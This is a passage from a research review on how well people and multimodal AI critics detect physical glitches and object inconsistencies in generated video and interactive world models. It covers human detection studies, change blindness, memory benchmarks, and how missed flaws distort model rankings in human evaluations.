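"Reliably" is too strong for the third-person clips. The hit rate equals J plus the false alarm rate, so if viewers rejected a tenth of the real third-person clips, they caught only about 35% of the glitched clips from Kling. To catch 75%, they would have had to reject half the real clips. These glitches were also clear enough that someone had picked them out beforehand. But the instructions encouraged caution, so viewers probably reported fewer glitches than they saw.

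Viewers did better on first-person clips. At the same 10% false alarm rate, they would have caught between 58% and 72% of the glitched clips. This is probably due more to the generators than to the viewers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators were trained on little first-person footage and perform poorly when the camera moves as much as a cook's head does. In *IntPhys 2*, where the researchers controlled the errors, people were slightly less accurate on most kinds of violation when the camera moved.

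Viewers' success also depended on the type of physics. In third-person clips, they were generally better at noticing errors in the motion of rigid objects and in solids that change shape than errors in optics and heat. In the kitchen clips, they did best when something was cut, broken or mixed, and worse with heating, friction, and flowing liquids or grains. For example, a carrot visibly stays whole if a knife passes through without dividing it, but butter that melts too slowly looks much like butter that melts at the right speed.

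The low scores for optics fit the experiments on shadows and reflections, in which people missed large errors. But J could also be low because generators make smaller errors in optics than in collisions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how wrong each clip was independently of how wrong it looked. The same measure would help explain why the study found a higher J for faster and more abrupt processes. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that generators handle rapid change poorly, which is plausible, but rapid changes might also be easier to see.

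### Ninety annotators with slow motion

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 90 people with degrees in science or engineering to examine the generated clips in detail. After six training sessions, the annotators marked the time of each glitch to a tenth of a second, chose a category for it, and explained in writing what was wrong. They could slow the clips down as they worked. Two annotators worked on each clip independently, and a senior annotator reviewed their work and settled disagreements.

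People found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. The average clip had 1.3 glitches in third person and 1.6 in first person. The average severity was a little above 3 on a scale from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (severe).

The results for individual generators depended heavily on viewpoint:

| Generator | Third-person clips with a glitch | First-person clips with a glitch |
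|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

Kling had the fewest glitched clips in third person and Wan had the fewest in first person, so the ranking of these two generators depends on the viewpoint tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that commercial developers prioritize cinematic looks, which helps in third-person scenes but does little to keep objects stable when the camera is on someone's head.

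In both first-person and third-person clips, abrupt changes in an object's texture or fine structure were among the most common problems. In third-person clips, materials also often behaved wrongly, such as liquids acting like solids. In first-person clips, objects often appeared, vanished, duplicated themselves or turned into something else. Many of these glitches are continuity errors, which viewers in the film experiments usually missed. Ordinary viewers might catch many of the abrupt changes that happen in full view, but would probably miss more of those that happen behind a hand or during a quick camera turn.

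The annotators' figures are not directly comparable with those of the 16 ordinary viewers, who saw a selected set of clips at normal speed and answered a simpler question. The annotators also worked only on generated clips, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 83.3%. People whose job is to find glitches, and who can study a clip in slow motion, may also report some in real footage. The annotators had to explain each glitch and a senior colleague reviewed their work, which should have removed many false alarms, but nobody knows how many remained.

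### Machine critics of late 2025

A machine critic is a model, usually one that reads both images and text, that a developer uses to find flaws in generated output. Zhang and colleagues gave ten of them the same task as the untrained viewers. The best J was 0.19 for third-person clips and 0.10 for first-person clips, far below the viewers' scores. The critics usually erred by accepting nearly everything. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, missed over 74.4% of the glitched third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones.

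Neither showing the critics more frames nor letting them reason longer helped much. When the researchers showed ten frames per second instead of one, Gemini's J on third-person clips from Kling fell from 0.14 to 0.08. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason at length before answering changed their scores by at most about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the part of the model that processes images misses a brief glitch, reasoning in words cannot recover it.

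The critics' explanations were often wrong too. In one clip, a piece of ice sprayed water for no reason and then grew as it melted. The annotators recorded both errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a shadow artefact that was not there. A developer who relied on such a critic would be misled about what to fix even when the verdict was correct. Most of these models date from late 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer critics can do.

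### Where viewers look

Detection rates alone do not show why a viewer missed a flaw. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half real and half made with Veo 3.1. None showed identifiable people. Half the clips came from physics demonstrations, such as a lit match going into a glass of water, and half from professional footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport. Each participant first watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence, then watched 20 others and judged whether each was generated.

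The participants judged 66.4% of the clips correctly, and 36 of the 40 participants did better than 50%. They accepted a generated clip as real in 18.1% of all their answers and rejected a real one in 15.5%, which gives a J of about 0.33. They judged 70.8% of the physics clips correctly and 62.0% of the professional ones. That difference is suggestive at best, because individual scores within each set had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points.

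When people looked for signs of AI in the generated clips, their eyes rested more briefly on each spot and jumped farther between spots. In one clip, a flame bursts a balloon while a stick nearby turns into two. People who only had to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon, but those checking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the sticks. This fits the inattentional blindness experiments, in which people's task affected what they noticed.

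In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who believed the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture than people who recognised it as generated. They may have missed the colour change because they were looking elsewhere, or the others may have looked at the tennis ball more because they had noticed the change, since someone who sees a ball changing colour will probably keep looking at it. Shi and colleagues offer the balloon and the tennis ball as single examples, so they cannot show how often people miss an error because they are looking elsewhere.

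People who wrongly accepted a generated clip as real looked at more spots than people who correctly rejected one, apparently because they kept searching until they gave up. The DF26 participants also took longer over wrong answers (a median of 8.7 seconds) than over right ones (6.5 seconds). An evaluator who discards quick answers to improve accuracy might therefore discard many of the correct ones.

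Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in eye movements between real and generated clips. People's pupils were larger when they judged generated clips, but the researchers had not matched the clips for brightness, which also affects pupil size. The study therefore gives no evidence that eye movements or pupil size distinguish generated footage when the viewer does not. But the researchers averaged these measures over whole clips, so they could easily have missed a single glance at a flaw.

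Afterwards, 25 participants said they had looked for specific errors, such as breaches of physics, and 15 said they had relied on a general impression. One complaint from the second group was that everything looked too perfect. A viewer who judges clips this way can reject a generated clip that contains no errors, which may be one reason why clips from a generator that wins preference votes can be easy to recognise.

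### Similar scores, opposite conclusions

Shykula and colleagues conclude that people can no longer tell fake from real, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary viewers reliably see physical glitches. The scores in the two studies overlap, even though their conclusions seem to conflict.

| Clips | Question | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, animals, nature and cities | Authenticity | 0.14 | Runway |
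| History, film and nature | Authenticity | about 0.21 | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Third-person physical processes | Plausibility | 0.25–0.37 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Public speaking | Authenticity | 0.29 | Shykula and colleagues |
| Physics demonstrations and professional footage | Authenticity | 0.33 | Shi and colleagues |
| Wars, disasters and other crises | Authenticity | 0.38 | Liang and colleagues |
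| Older face-swap and animation sets | Authenticity | 0.43 and 0.50 | Shykula and colleagues |
| First-person kitchen scenes | Plausibility | 0.48–0.62 | Zhang and colleagues |

At a J of about 0.3, people miss a large share of fakes, which is a concern for research on disinformation, but they still do better than machine critics that score 0.1. J also changes with how cautious the viewer is, so small differences in the table mean little.

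Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of clips. Someone who talks to a camera for five seconds barely touches anything, and a generator that starts from a real frame has to add little. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which things collide, melt, pour and break, then kept the clips with visible errors. People can easily be near chance on the first kind of clip and well above it on the second. None of these studies asked the same people both questions about the same clips, which would compare the two abilities directly.

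A low authenticity score also doesn't show whether clips have hidden flaws. The LTX clips may have contained errors that nobody could see, or they may have contained no errors, and the score would be the same. Both cases are equally bad for someone trying to stop fake news footage, but the difference matters to a developer because the human ratings are wrong only in the first case.

Plausibility studies avoid this ambiguity by starting from clips with known glitches, but those are only the glitches that a person noticed. Zhang and colleagues dropped 379 of their 1,500 source videos during screening, and the generated versions of those videos may have had no flaws or may have had flaws that the screeners missed. If annotators watching in slow motion also miss a flaw, it does not appear in the dataset, so missing it cannot lower the score of any viewer or machine critic.

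Statistics can recover part of what is missing. Suppose two annotators independently search the same clips. One finds 60 flaws and the other 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second annotator has found two-thirds of the first one's flaws (40 of 60), so the second annotator's 50 are probably about two-thirds of the total. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations:

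total ≈ (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Together, the annotators found 70 flaws out of an estimated 75, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the clips also contain 100 flaws that neither annotator could ever see, the counts are still 60, 50 and 40, and the formula still gives 75.

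## Can a person tell whether a simulated world stays consistent?

Two annotators can compare the flaws they found only if they watched the same thing. In an interactive world they usually haven't, because each visitor chooses a route and the model generates only what lies along it. Suppose a flaw appears on one route in 50. If ten raters each take one random route, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of them encounters it, however perceptive they are. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 sessions.

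Flaws can also arise off screen. A conventional game stores every object in the computer's memory and draws only the ones in view, so a blue mug stays blue while the player looks elsewhere. Many world models keep no such record. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, describe GameNGen, a model that imitates the 1993 shooting game *DOOM*. It draws each new frame from the probability distribution

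q(oₙ | o₁ … oₙ₋₁, a₁ … aₙ)

where o stands for frames and a for the player's key presses. In practice GameNGen gets only the last 64 frames, which at 20 frames a second is 3.2 seconds of history. Anything that has been out of view for longer is missing from its input, so it has to guess from whatever clues remain. It can guess whether the enemies in an area are dead, for example, from the ammunition and health figures on the screen. Some guesses go wrong in odd ways. If the player keeps shooting, an enemy may appear, because in the training recordings shooting usually meant that an enemy was there. A player would probably take that enemy for part of the game.

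Sessions can also run too long for anyone to remember the details. *LongForcing* (2026) includes stress tests that run an interactive world for up to 24 hours. Yet *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark of long-run stability, reports that most evaluations of such models use clips of only five to ten seconds.

### A mug behind the camera

Suppose a visitor to a simulated café sees a waiter pouring coffee into a blue mug, turns the camera to the rainy window for ten seconds, and turns back. The mug is now green. To report the change, the visitor must have:

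1. looked at the mug before turning away
2. taken in its colour, and not just that it was a mug
3. remembered the colour while looking at the rain
4. turned back far enough to see the mug, and looked at it again
5. compared the new colour with the old one
6. judged that nobody in the café could have swapped the mug
7. said so.

If 80% of the visitors who reached each step completed it, only 21% of all visitors would report the change. The 80% is a made-up figure, but the experiments on change blindness suggest that people often fail at the second, third and fifth steps.

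The sixth step is harder here than when a sleeve hid the mug for half a second, because ten seconds is long enough for the waiter to fetch another mug. The green mug may therefore not be a flaw, and a visitor who notices it can reasonably accept it.

Now suppose the mug comes back blue and exactly as full as before, although the waiter was pouring the whole time. The mug should be fuller, but a visitor who compares it with their memory will find a perfect match. To catch the error, they have to work out what should have happened while they were looking away. The change blindness experiments did not test this, because an object that stayed the same was never an error in them.

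### Tests that look away and back

Benchmark designers can expose inconsistencies in a simulated world by scripting the camera to show an object, turn away while something happens to it, and return. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with 360 reference clips, of which 196 were made with a game engine and 164 were filmed indoors and show processes such as pouring powder. Ten models each received the first frame and a written prompt, and seven also received camera or action commands.

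To check whether the object came back, a program searched for it in every frame after the camera's return. The score is

(sum of the program's confidence in the frames where it found the object) / (number of frames after the return).

HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest in these June 2026 results, with 0.582, followed by LingBot-World with 0.381. Even a perfect clip would probably score somewhat below 1, because the program rarely assigns full confidence. But the score is lenient in one way, since a search for "mug" would accept a mug of any color.

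Chen and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro answer yes-or-no questions about each clip, including some about whether the object kept its identity and state. HunyuanWorldPlay passed 55.6% of these memory questions. LTX-Video passed 57.0%, but largely because it barely moved its camera, so the object often never left the picture. A rater who judged only whether objects stayed the same could likewise reward a model for keeping them in view.

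People took part in this study only to check the questions. Researchers and engineers gave 30 sets of answers about the real reference clips, and their majority answers matched the machine's 92.9% of the time. This agreement supports the wording of the questions, but it does not show how well people or the machine would spot errors in generated clips.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that same month, with 23 models and 9,600 videos. In one scene, a cat starts on the floor and, according to the prompt, jumps onto the bed. When the camera turns away and comes back, the cat should be on the bed, but it may still be on the floor or have vanished, or there may be two cats.

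Only 2,073 of the videos (22%) hid the object and then showed it again clearly enough to judge. The share was 3.3% for Kling 2.6 and 73% for Gen3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from existing footage. As with LTX-Video, some models whose camera rarely turned away had the best scores for what stayed in view.

A machine critic then answered questions about the returned object's position and state. The scores below are the average probability it assigned to the right answers.

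| What happened to the object | Position on return | State on return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moved nor changed | 0.678 | 0.618 |
| Moved | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| Changed in place | 0.601 | 0.547 |
| Moved and changed | 0.641 | 0.603 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that models fail more on changes of state than on changes of location. Models did worst when an object changed without moving, as when someone folds a blanket on a bed. The researchers suggest that this is because such a change doesn't give the model a new target location, as movement does.

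This finding shows which events lead to errors, not which kinds of error result. Objects that changed in place came back with worse positions as well as worse states, and the two scores fell by about the same amount. The scores are not success rates, so a score of 0.547 does not mean that 55% of the objects came back correctly. Even objects that neither moved nor changed scored only 0.618 for state.

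The paper's abstract describes the typical failure more narrowly, as models bringing an object back in the state they left it in. In one of the paper's examples, a cup that should have been knocked over returns upright, which fits that description. But in others, a blanket comes back folded the wrong way, and one seated person comes back as two crouching figures. Models evidently fail in several ways, and the average scores don't show how common each one is.

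Lu and colleagues also argue that making models bigger will not solve the problem. When one family of models grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters, its state score fell from 0.657 to 0.621. But these averages come from only 69 and 91 videos, and a video counted only if the object came back. The larger model may have brought back objects in harder scenes, so the drop is weak evidence for their claim.

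Annotators in the study gave 2,547 verdicts on 1,156 pairs of videos. Each verdict was about which video did better on a single point, such as whether the returned object was in the right state. The researchers could compare human and automatic verdicts on that point for 136 pairs, and they favoured opposite videos in only 8. This is good evidence for the automatic scores but little evidence of what people miss, because the annotators knew exactly what to check, and they would still have agreed with one another if they had all overlooked the same error.

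### Watching a world and playing in it

Valevski and colleagues ran the best-known human test of a playable world model in 2024. They showed ten raters short clips of GameNGen, which simulates *DOOM*, beside clips of the real game and asked which was real. The raters were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. The researchers then took three-second clips from sessions that had already run for five to ten minutes, to see whether errors had built up. In 150 of these comparisons, raters were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

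That result is impressive for picture quality, but the test could hardly have revealed memory failures. A three-second clip is about as long as the history GameNGen can use. If a door that the player opened two minutes earlier is now shut, a viewer can't tell from the clip that anything is wrong. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes GameNGen's visual quality as indistinguishable from the real game to human evaluators, but doesn't mention how short the clips were.

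Valevski and colleagues add that they could often recognise the real game after a few seconds of play. Knowing the model's weaknesses must have helped. They could also check for those weaknesses while playing, for instance by turning round to see whether something was still there, whereas a person watching a clip can't control the camera. Interaction can therefore help people who suspect flaws to find them, although it makes everyone else more likely to miss them.

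Later studies used longer material, but people mostly still only watched. For *Infinite-World* (2026), 30 volunteers with experience in computer vision or interactive media compared pairs of videos made by five models. Both videos in a pair started from the same frame and followed the same sequence of actions, which made the comparison fair, but the volunteers could not go back to check anything. Each comparison took about three minutes, or 1/480 of a 24-hour session, and each volunteer made at most ten to avoid fatigue.

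In *MIND-V* (2025), another 30 volunteers judged long videos of robots handling objects. They could replay the videos, and one criterion was whether objects continued to exist when out of sight.

The user study in *EchoWM* (2026) covered 200 cases and asked annotators to compare EchoWM with a rival on several kinds of consistency. Annotators rated both models good in 62% of judgements about preserving the starting scene, but in only 27% of judgements about keeping the layout and objects stable over time. The first result could mean that both models preserved the scene well or that annotators did not remember it well enough to see the differences. A comparison between two models cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many inconsistencies there were. To measure what people miss, researchers would have to plant known inconsistencies in a generated world, let people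 explore it, and count how many they report. Published studies of that kind are hard to find.

### Rooms that change behind people's backs

Virtual reality is the closest substitute, because its designers have made such changes on purpose. A person in a headset can walk only as far as the real room allows. Suma, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Change Blindness for Redirection in Virtual Environments*, fitted a virtual office building with 12 rooms and 60-foot corridors into a space 14 feet square. When a visitor walked up to the desk in a room, a monitor lit up to hold their attention, and the software moved the door behind them to another wall, along with the corridor outside. The visitor then left by the moved door and walked in a new direction without reaching the edge of the real room.

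Researchers moved part of a virtual world 12 times for each of 77 people, and only one person definitely noticed. The 37 people in the first experiment rated a list of statements from 0 (did not notice) to 6 (very obvious). The average for "I saw that something in the virtual world had moved" was 1.0, no higher than for statements about things that had never happened. The researchers then told everyone that objects had changed places and asked which ones. One experienced gamer correctly named the door. The others said they had noticed nothing or named objects that had not moved, such as the waste bin.

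In their second experiment, Suma and colleagues tried to get participants to notice the change. They gave half of the 40 participants a 150-degree field of view and asked openly leading questions afterwards, but nobody reported having noticed it during the visit. One participant worked it out from the questions and said that anything odd had seemed to come from being in an unfamiliar virtual world. When participants were asked to sketch one room, 22 drew the door in its original corner, 14 drew it in the middle of the wall, and one drew it in its new position.

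In the change blindness experiments with simple displays, people noticed layout changes more easily than swapped objects. Here, participants missed a layout change that affected where they walked. One likely reason is that they had turned round in the meantime. Suma and colleagues cite earlier work in which people detected fewer changes to a virtual scene when they were moving through it themselves.

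The participants did sense that something was off, but they did not trace it to the door. In the first experiment, they gave "I felt like I was turning in circles" an average rating of 4.0, by far the highest on the list, and they had in fact been circling a small room. A visitor to a generated world might likewise find it vaguely wrong without being able to say why.

These results are an extreme case because the software controlled when each change happened, the visitors took a fixed route, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. A world model's errors are not timed so carefully, but many of them also happen while the visitor is looking elsewhere.

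People can miss large changes that happen while they are looking at a scene. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) put people in virtual copies of real places, tracked their eyes, and removed the colour from everything except the area around where each person was looking. In the most extreme version, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the observers failed to notice. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review, treats it as an open question whether the brain constantly fills in missing detail from memory and expectation or does so only when the task requires it. Either way, a visitor who is free to look anywhere has a fair chance of missing a flaw at the edge of their view.

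Programmers use the same limits to save computing time. Suma and colleagues mention earlier work that relied on change blindness to draw scenes faster with no apparent loss of quality. Games commonly simulate distant or unseen objects more crudely than those in front of the player. But a game that stops animating a waiter in the next room still stores where the waiter is, while a world model may have to generate the waiter from scratch when the player returns.

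### When an unnoticed inconsistency matters

In entertainment, an inconsistency that nobody notices may do no harm. The participant who worked out that the doors had moved said this had made little difference to the experience. There are exceptions, such as a detective game in which the colour of the mug is a clue.

An inconsistent simulated world can harm a robot's training even if no one notices the inconsistency. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a robot knocks over a cup while reaching for a plate, turns to the sink, and turns back to find the cup upright. Training in this world gives a program no incentive to avoid knocking cups over, because the damage disappears when the robot looks away. If developers also test the program in this world, they will record a success that would have been a failure in a real kitchen. Checking the outcome does not help, because the simulator generated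 that too.

Many other inconsistencies don't affect the task. If a poster changes colour while the robot lifts a carrot, the trial's result is the same. In the robot studies described earlier, simulated scores tracked real ones closely, so a simulator can be useful without being consistent in every detail.

In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, Oh and Yun (2026) tested whether visual anomalies make simulated results less accurate. They had OpenVLA, a robot-control program, attempt five tasks inside a world model and made 30 videos of each. Software scored the videos for anomalies such as warped shapes. The researchers then compared the ten videos with the fewest anomalies, the ten with the most, and ten others made without filtering. GPT-4o judged whether the robot had succeeded. The table gives success rates in per cent.

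| Task | Real robot | Fewest anomalies | Most anomalies | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot | 100 | 73 | 86 | 70 |
| Lift eggplant | 75 | 64 | 84 | 74 |
| Put carrot on plate | 80 | 75 | 39 | 48 |
| Stack blue cup on pink cup | 45 | 79 | 72 | 63 |
| Put a cup on plate | 95 | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| Average | 79.0 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 66.2 |

Oh and Yun conclude that removing videos with many anomalies narrows the gap between simulation and reality. The averages across tasks move in that direction, but overestimates on some tasks cancel out underestimates on others. When each task is compared separately, the videos with the fewest anomalies missed the real success rate by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for the unfiltered videos and 23 for those with the most anomalies. On two of the five tasks, the videos with the fewest anomalies were further from the real rate than the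 unfiltered ones.

The samples are also small. Each average comes from 50 videos, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about nine points, which is more than the 8.4-point difference between the cleanest videos and the unfiltered ones. Oh and Yun report much smaller margins of error, but these measure how much GPT-4o's scores vary when it judges the same videos repeatedly. The real-robot figures come from only ten trials per task.

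One of the failures happened because the robot missed the eggplant completely. Nothing touched or bent, so the video looked clean and scored well. The software compares successive frames, so it can detect an eggplant changing shape as the robot grips it, but it was not designed to check whether an eggplant that leaves the picture comes back in the right state.

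## How much do missed flaws distort a human evaluation?

Raters can miss most of the flaws in two models' clips and still rank the models correctly, as long as they miss about the same share of each model's flaws. But the misses shrink the reported difference between the models, so an evaluator needs many more clips to detect it. If the worse model's flaws are harder to see, raters can rank it higher.

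### From flawed clips to flagged clips

Suppose that a share q of a model's clips have a flaw. Raters flag flawed clips at the hit rate h and sound clips at the false alarm rate f, so the share of all clips that they flag is

r = hq + f(1 − q)

For two models with flaws in shares q₁ and q₂ of their clips, subtracting one flagging rate from the other gives

r₁ − r₂ = (h − f)(q₁ − q₂)

The true gap shrinks by the factor h − f, which is Youden's J.

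In the table below, model A has flaws in 80% of its clips and model B in 60%. The bottom row uses a J of 0.25, the lowest that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary viewers, and assumes a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | A flagged | B flagged | Gap | Clips needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 20 points | about 80 |
| 95% | 5% | 77% | 59% | 18 points | about 100 |
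| 35% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 5 points | about 1,250 |

The last column shows how many clips give an evaluator an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. The formula is

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Because the formula squares the gap, cutting it from 18 points to 5 raises the number of clips about twelvefold. With only 100 clips per model, the raters in the bottom row would reveal the difference about one time in eight. A developer could easily conclude that A and B are equally good.

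Missed flaws usually make a model look better than it is, but false alarms can outweigh them when flaws are uncommon. At the rates in the bottom row, any model with flaws in fewer than about 13% of its clips looks worse than it is.

### How the worse model can win

The calculation so far assumes that raters are equally good at catching both models' flaws. But a model that swaps objects behind people's sleeves has an advantage over one that smears faces, because raters are more likely to miss the swaps. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the J values that Zhang and colleagues measured for third-person clips correspond to hit rates of 35% to 47%, depending on the generator.

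Suppose raters catch 35% of model A's flawed clips and 47% of model B's. They will flag 30% of A's clips and 32% of B's, so A looks slightly better although it has flaws in 80% of its clips and B in only 60%. If the false alarm rate is the same for both, the ranking reverses whenever

J_A / J_B < q_B / q_A

Here the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 0.75. A and B are invented, but they show that differences in visibility no larger than those between real generators can reverse a ranking. Collecting more clips makes this worse, because the wrong ranking eventually becomes statistically significant.

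### Five raters with the same blind spot

Adding raters helps if they miss different flaws. If five raters each have a 35% chance of flagging a flawed clip, independently of each other, the chance that at least one flags it is 88% (1 − 0.65⁵). The chance that at least one flags a flawless clip also rises, from 10% with one rater to 41% with five.

But the raters may all miss the same flaws. Suppose that every rater sees the flaw in 28% of the flawed clips, and nobody can see it in the other 72%. Raters then flag that 72% only as often as they flag clips without flaws. Each rater still has a hit rate of 35%, so results from one rater per clip look the same as before. The table compares the two cases for a panel of five.

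| A clip counts as flawed if | Flawed clips flagged (independent misses) | Sound clips flagged | J (independent misses) | J (shared misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single rater flags it | 35% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| any of five flags it | 88% | 41% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| at least two of five flag it | 57% | 8% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| at least three of five flag it | 24% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.28 |

When raters miss flaws independently, requiring two flags works best, and a majority vote does slightly worse than a single rater because most raters miss most flaws. When they all miss the same flaws, no voting rule or number of raters can raise J above 0.28, because the extra flags on flawed clips are false alarms that happen to land there. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that they caught the flaws.

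Which case is closer to the truth probably depends on the flaw. *Errors in visual search* concludes that misses may be almost completely random when a target is clearly visible, but that people consistently miss more of the targets that are hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected from random lapses. The experiment compared each person only with themselves, so it does not directly show that different people miss the same targets. But if the target causes the miss, other people are likely to miss it too, especially if they are all watching the same actor's face.

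Having raters work together is not a substitute for having them judge independently. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had two people search for rare targets as a team, but this did not help them find more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

An evaluator can use a set of clips known to be flawed to test whether raters tend to miss the same flaws. If five raters each catch the flaw in 35% of the clips, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it in about 12% of the clips. If all five miss it in many more clips than that, their misses are correlated.

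### Long sessions and rare flaws

A rater's hit rate can also fall during a working day. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth developed a test for the British air force, which needed people to watch radar screens. Participants watched a clock hand for over two hours and reported rare irregularities in its movement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* recounts that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without making mistakes. Psychologists call the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, shows the same decline in results from three laboratories, with about 30 signals an hour. It also describes an experiment in which people's responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

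A small decline in raters' hit rate can look like a difference between models. Suppose two models both have flaws in 80% of their clips, and raters watch all of one model's clips before the other's. If the hit rate falls from 35% in the first half to 30% in the second, raters flag 30% of the first model's clips and 26% of the second's. That difference is almost as large as the one between A and B. Shuffling the clips removes this bias, but raters still miss flaws.

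*Beyond detection rate* argues that most vigilance studies rely on a single measure, such as detection rate, which cannot separate poorer attention from greater reluctance to respond. The findings of these studies may also transfer poorly to video. People in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas a medical scan stays on screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A generated clip falls between the two, because a flaw may last half a second but the rater may be able to replay it.

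People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw rare targets but had already pressed the "no" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to find tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the percentage of targets missed.

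| Displays with a target | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 10% | 19 | 10 |
| 2% | 31 | 10 |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed about as many targets as the first. After corrections, the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were errors of action, not perception. They also cautioned that rushed responses probably do not explain misses in radiology, because their participants averaged under three seconds per display, while radiologists often spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A rater who has to submit a verdict before the next clip appears is in a similar position to the participants who could not correct themselves.

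The false alarm rates support the view that people saw rare targets as well as common ones. Without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as targets became rarer. Group averages give a sensitivity (d′) of 3.7 both when half the displays had a target and when 2% did, but a criterion (c) that rose from 0.59 to 1.37, meaning people needed more evidence before reporting a target.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more cautious (a standardised difference of 1.80) but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the estimate. The researchers could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

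The shift was much larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare the targets are when their "no" answers are constantly confirmed. They describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe with moving road scenes, in which rare hazards made people respond more cautiously only when they received feedback. Raters of generated video seldom get feedback, because usually nobody knows the right answer, so they may be affected less than one would expect from the original 7% and 30%.

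Without feedback, people can shift the other way. Levari and colleagues found that people sorting items one at a time start to include more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Raters might likewise start to flag trivial oddities as generators improve. In the visual search experiments, however, withholding feedback usually weakened the cautious shift without reversing it.

Flaws are still common, at least in scenes with a lot of physical action, where expert annotators found them in most clips. But a particular kind of flaw, such as an object swapped behind an obstruction, may appear in only one clip in a hundred. If flaws become rarer overall, changes in the raters' criterion will distort comparisons between old and new models. Slowing raters down may not prevent this. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that giving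 up too soon was not the reason people missed rare targets in moving displays.

### What real protocols control

Some evaluations of generated video give raters far more help than others. In *PhysInOne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained video generators on simulated physical scenes and asked 34 people to rank 801 generated videos by physical plausibility. Before ranking a group of videos, each rater watched the correct simulation of the same scene. The raters considered six criteria, including smooth motion, stable shapes and whether objects appeared or vanished. They saw the videos in random order and did not know which model had made each one.

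The reference video makes many errors easier to catch, because raters no longer have to work out where a ball should land. But one criterion was how closely objects followed the reference in timing and direction, so a physically possible bounce to the left could lose marks if the simulated ball went right. None of the six criteria mentions colour, so a rater who followed the list strictly might not penalise the mug that turns green.

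Zhou and colleagues did not allow ties. The average scores of the ten models add up to 45, which suggests that raters ranked ten videos from 0 to 9. Forcing raters to choose an order can reveal faint impressions that they would not report as flaws. When there is no visible difference, it adds only noise, which averages out over many judgements. But ranks don't show how many flaws the videos have, so the scores would stay the same if all ten models improved equally.

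*WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for training generators to keep scenes consistent. It compared the method with five alternatives on the same 20 scenes, which gave 100 pairs of videos. Three raters judged each pair side by side, with left and right positions randomised and ties allowed. The method won 71.3% of judgements on whether the background stayed coherent, 75.0% on whether the subject moved plausibly and kept its appearance, and 76.0% on overall preference. It lost about 11% of judgements on each question.

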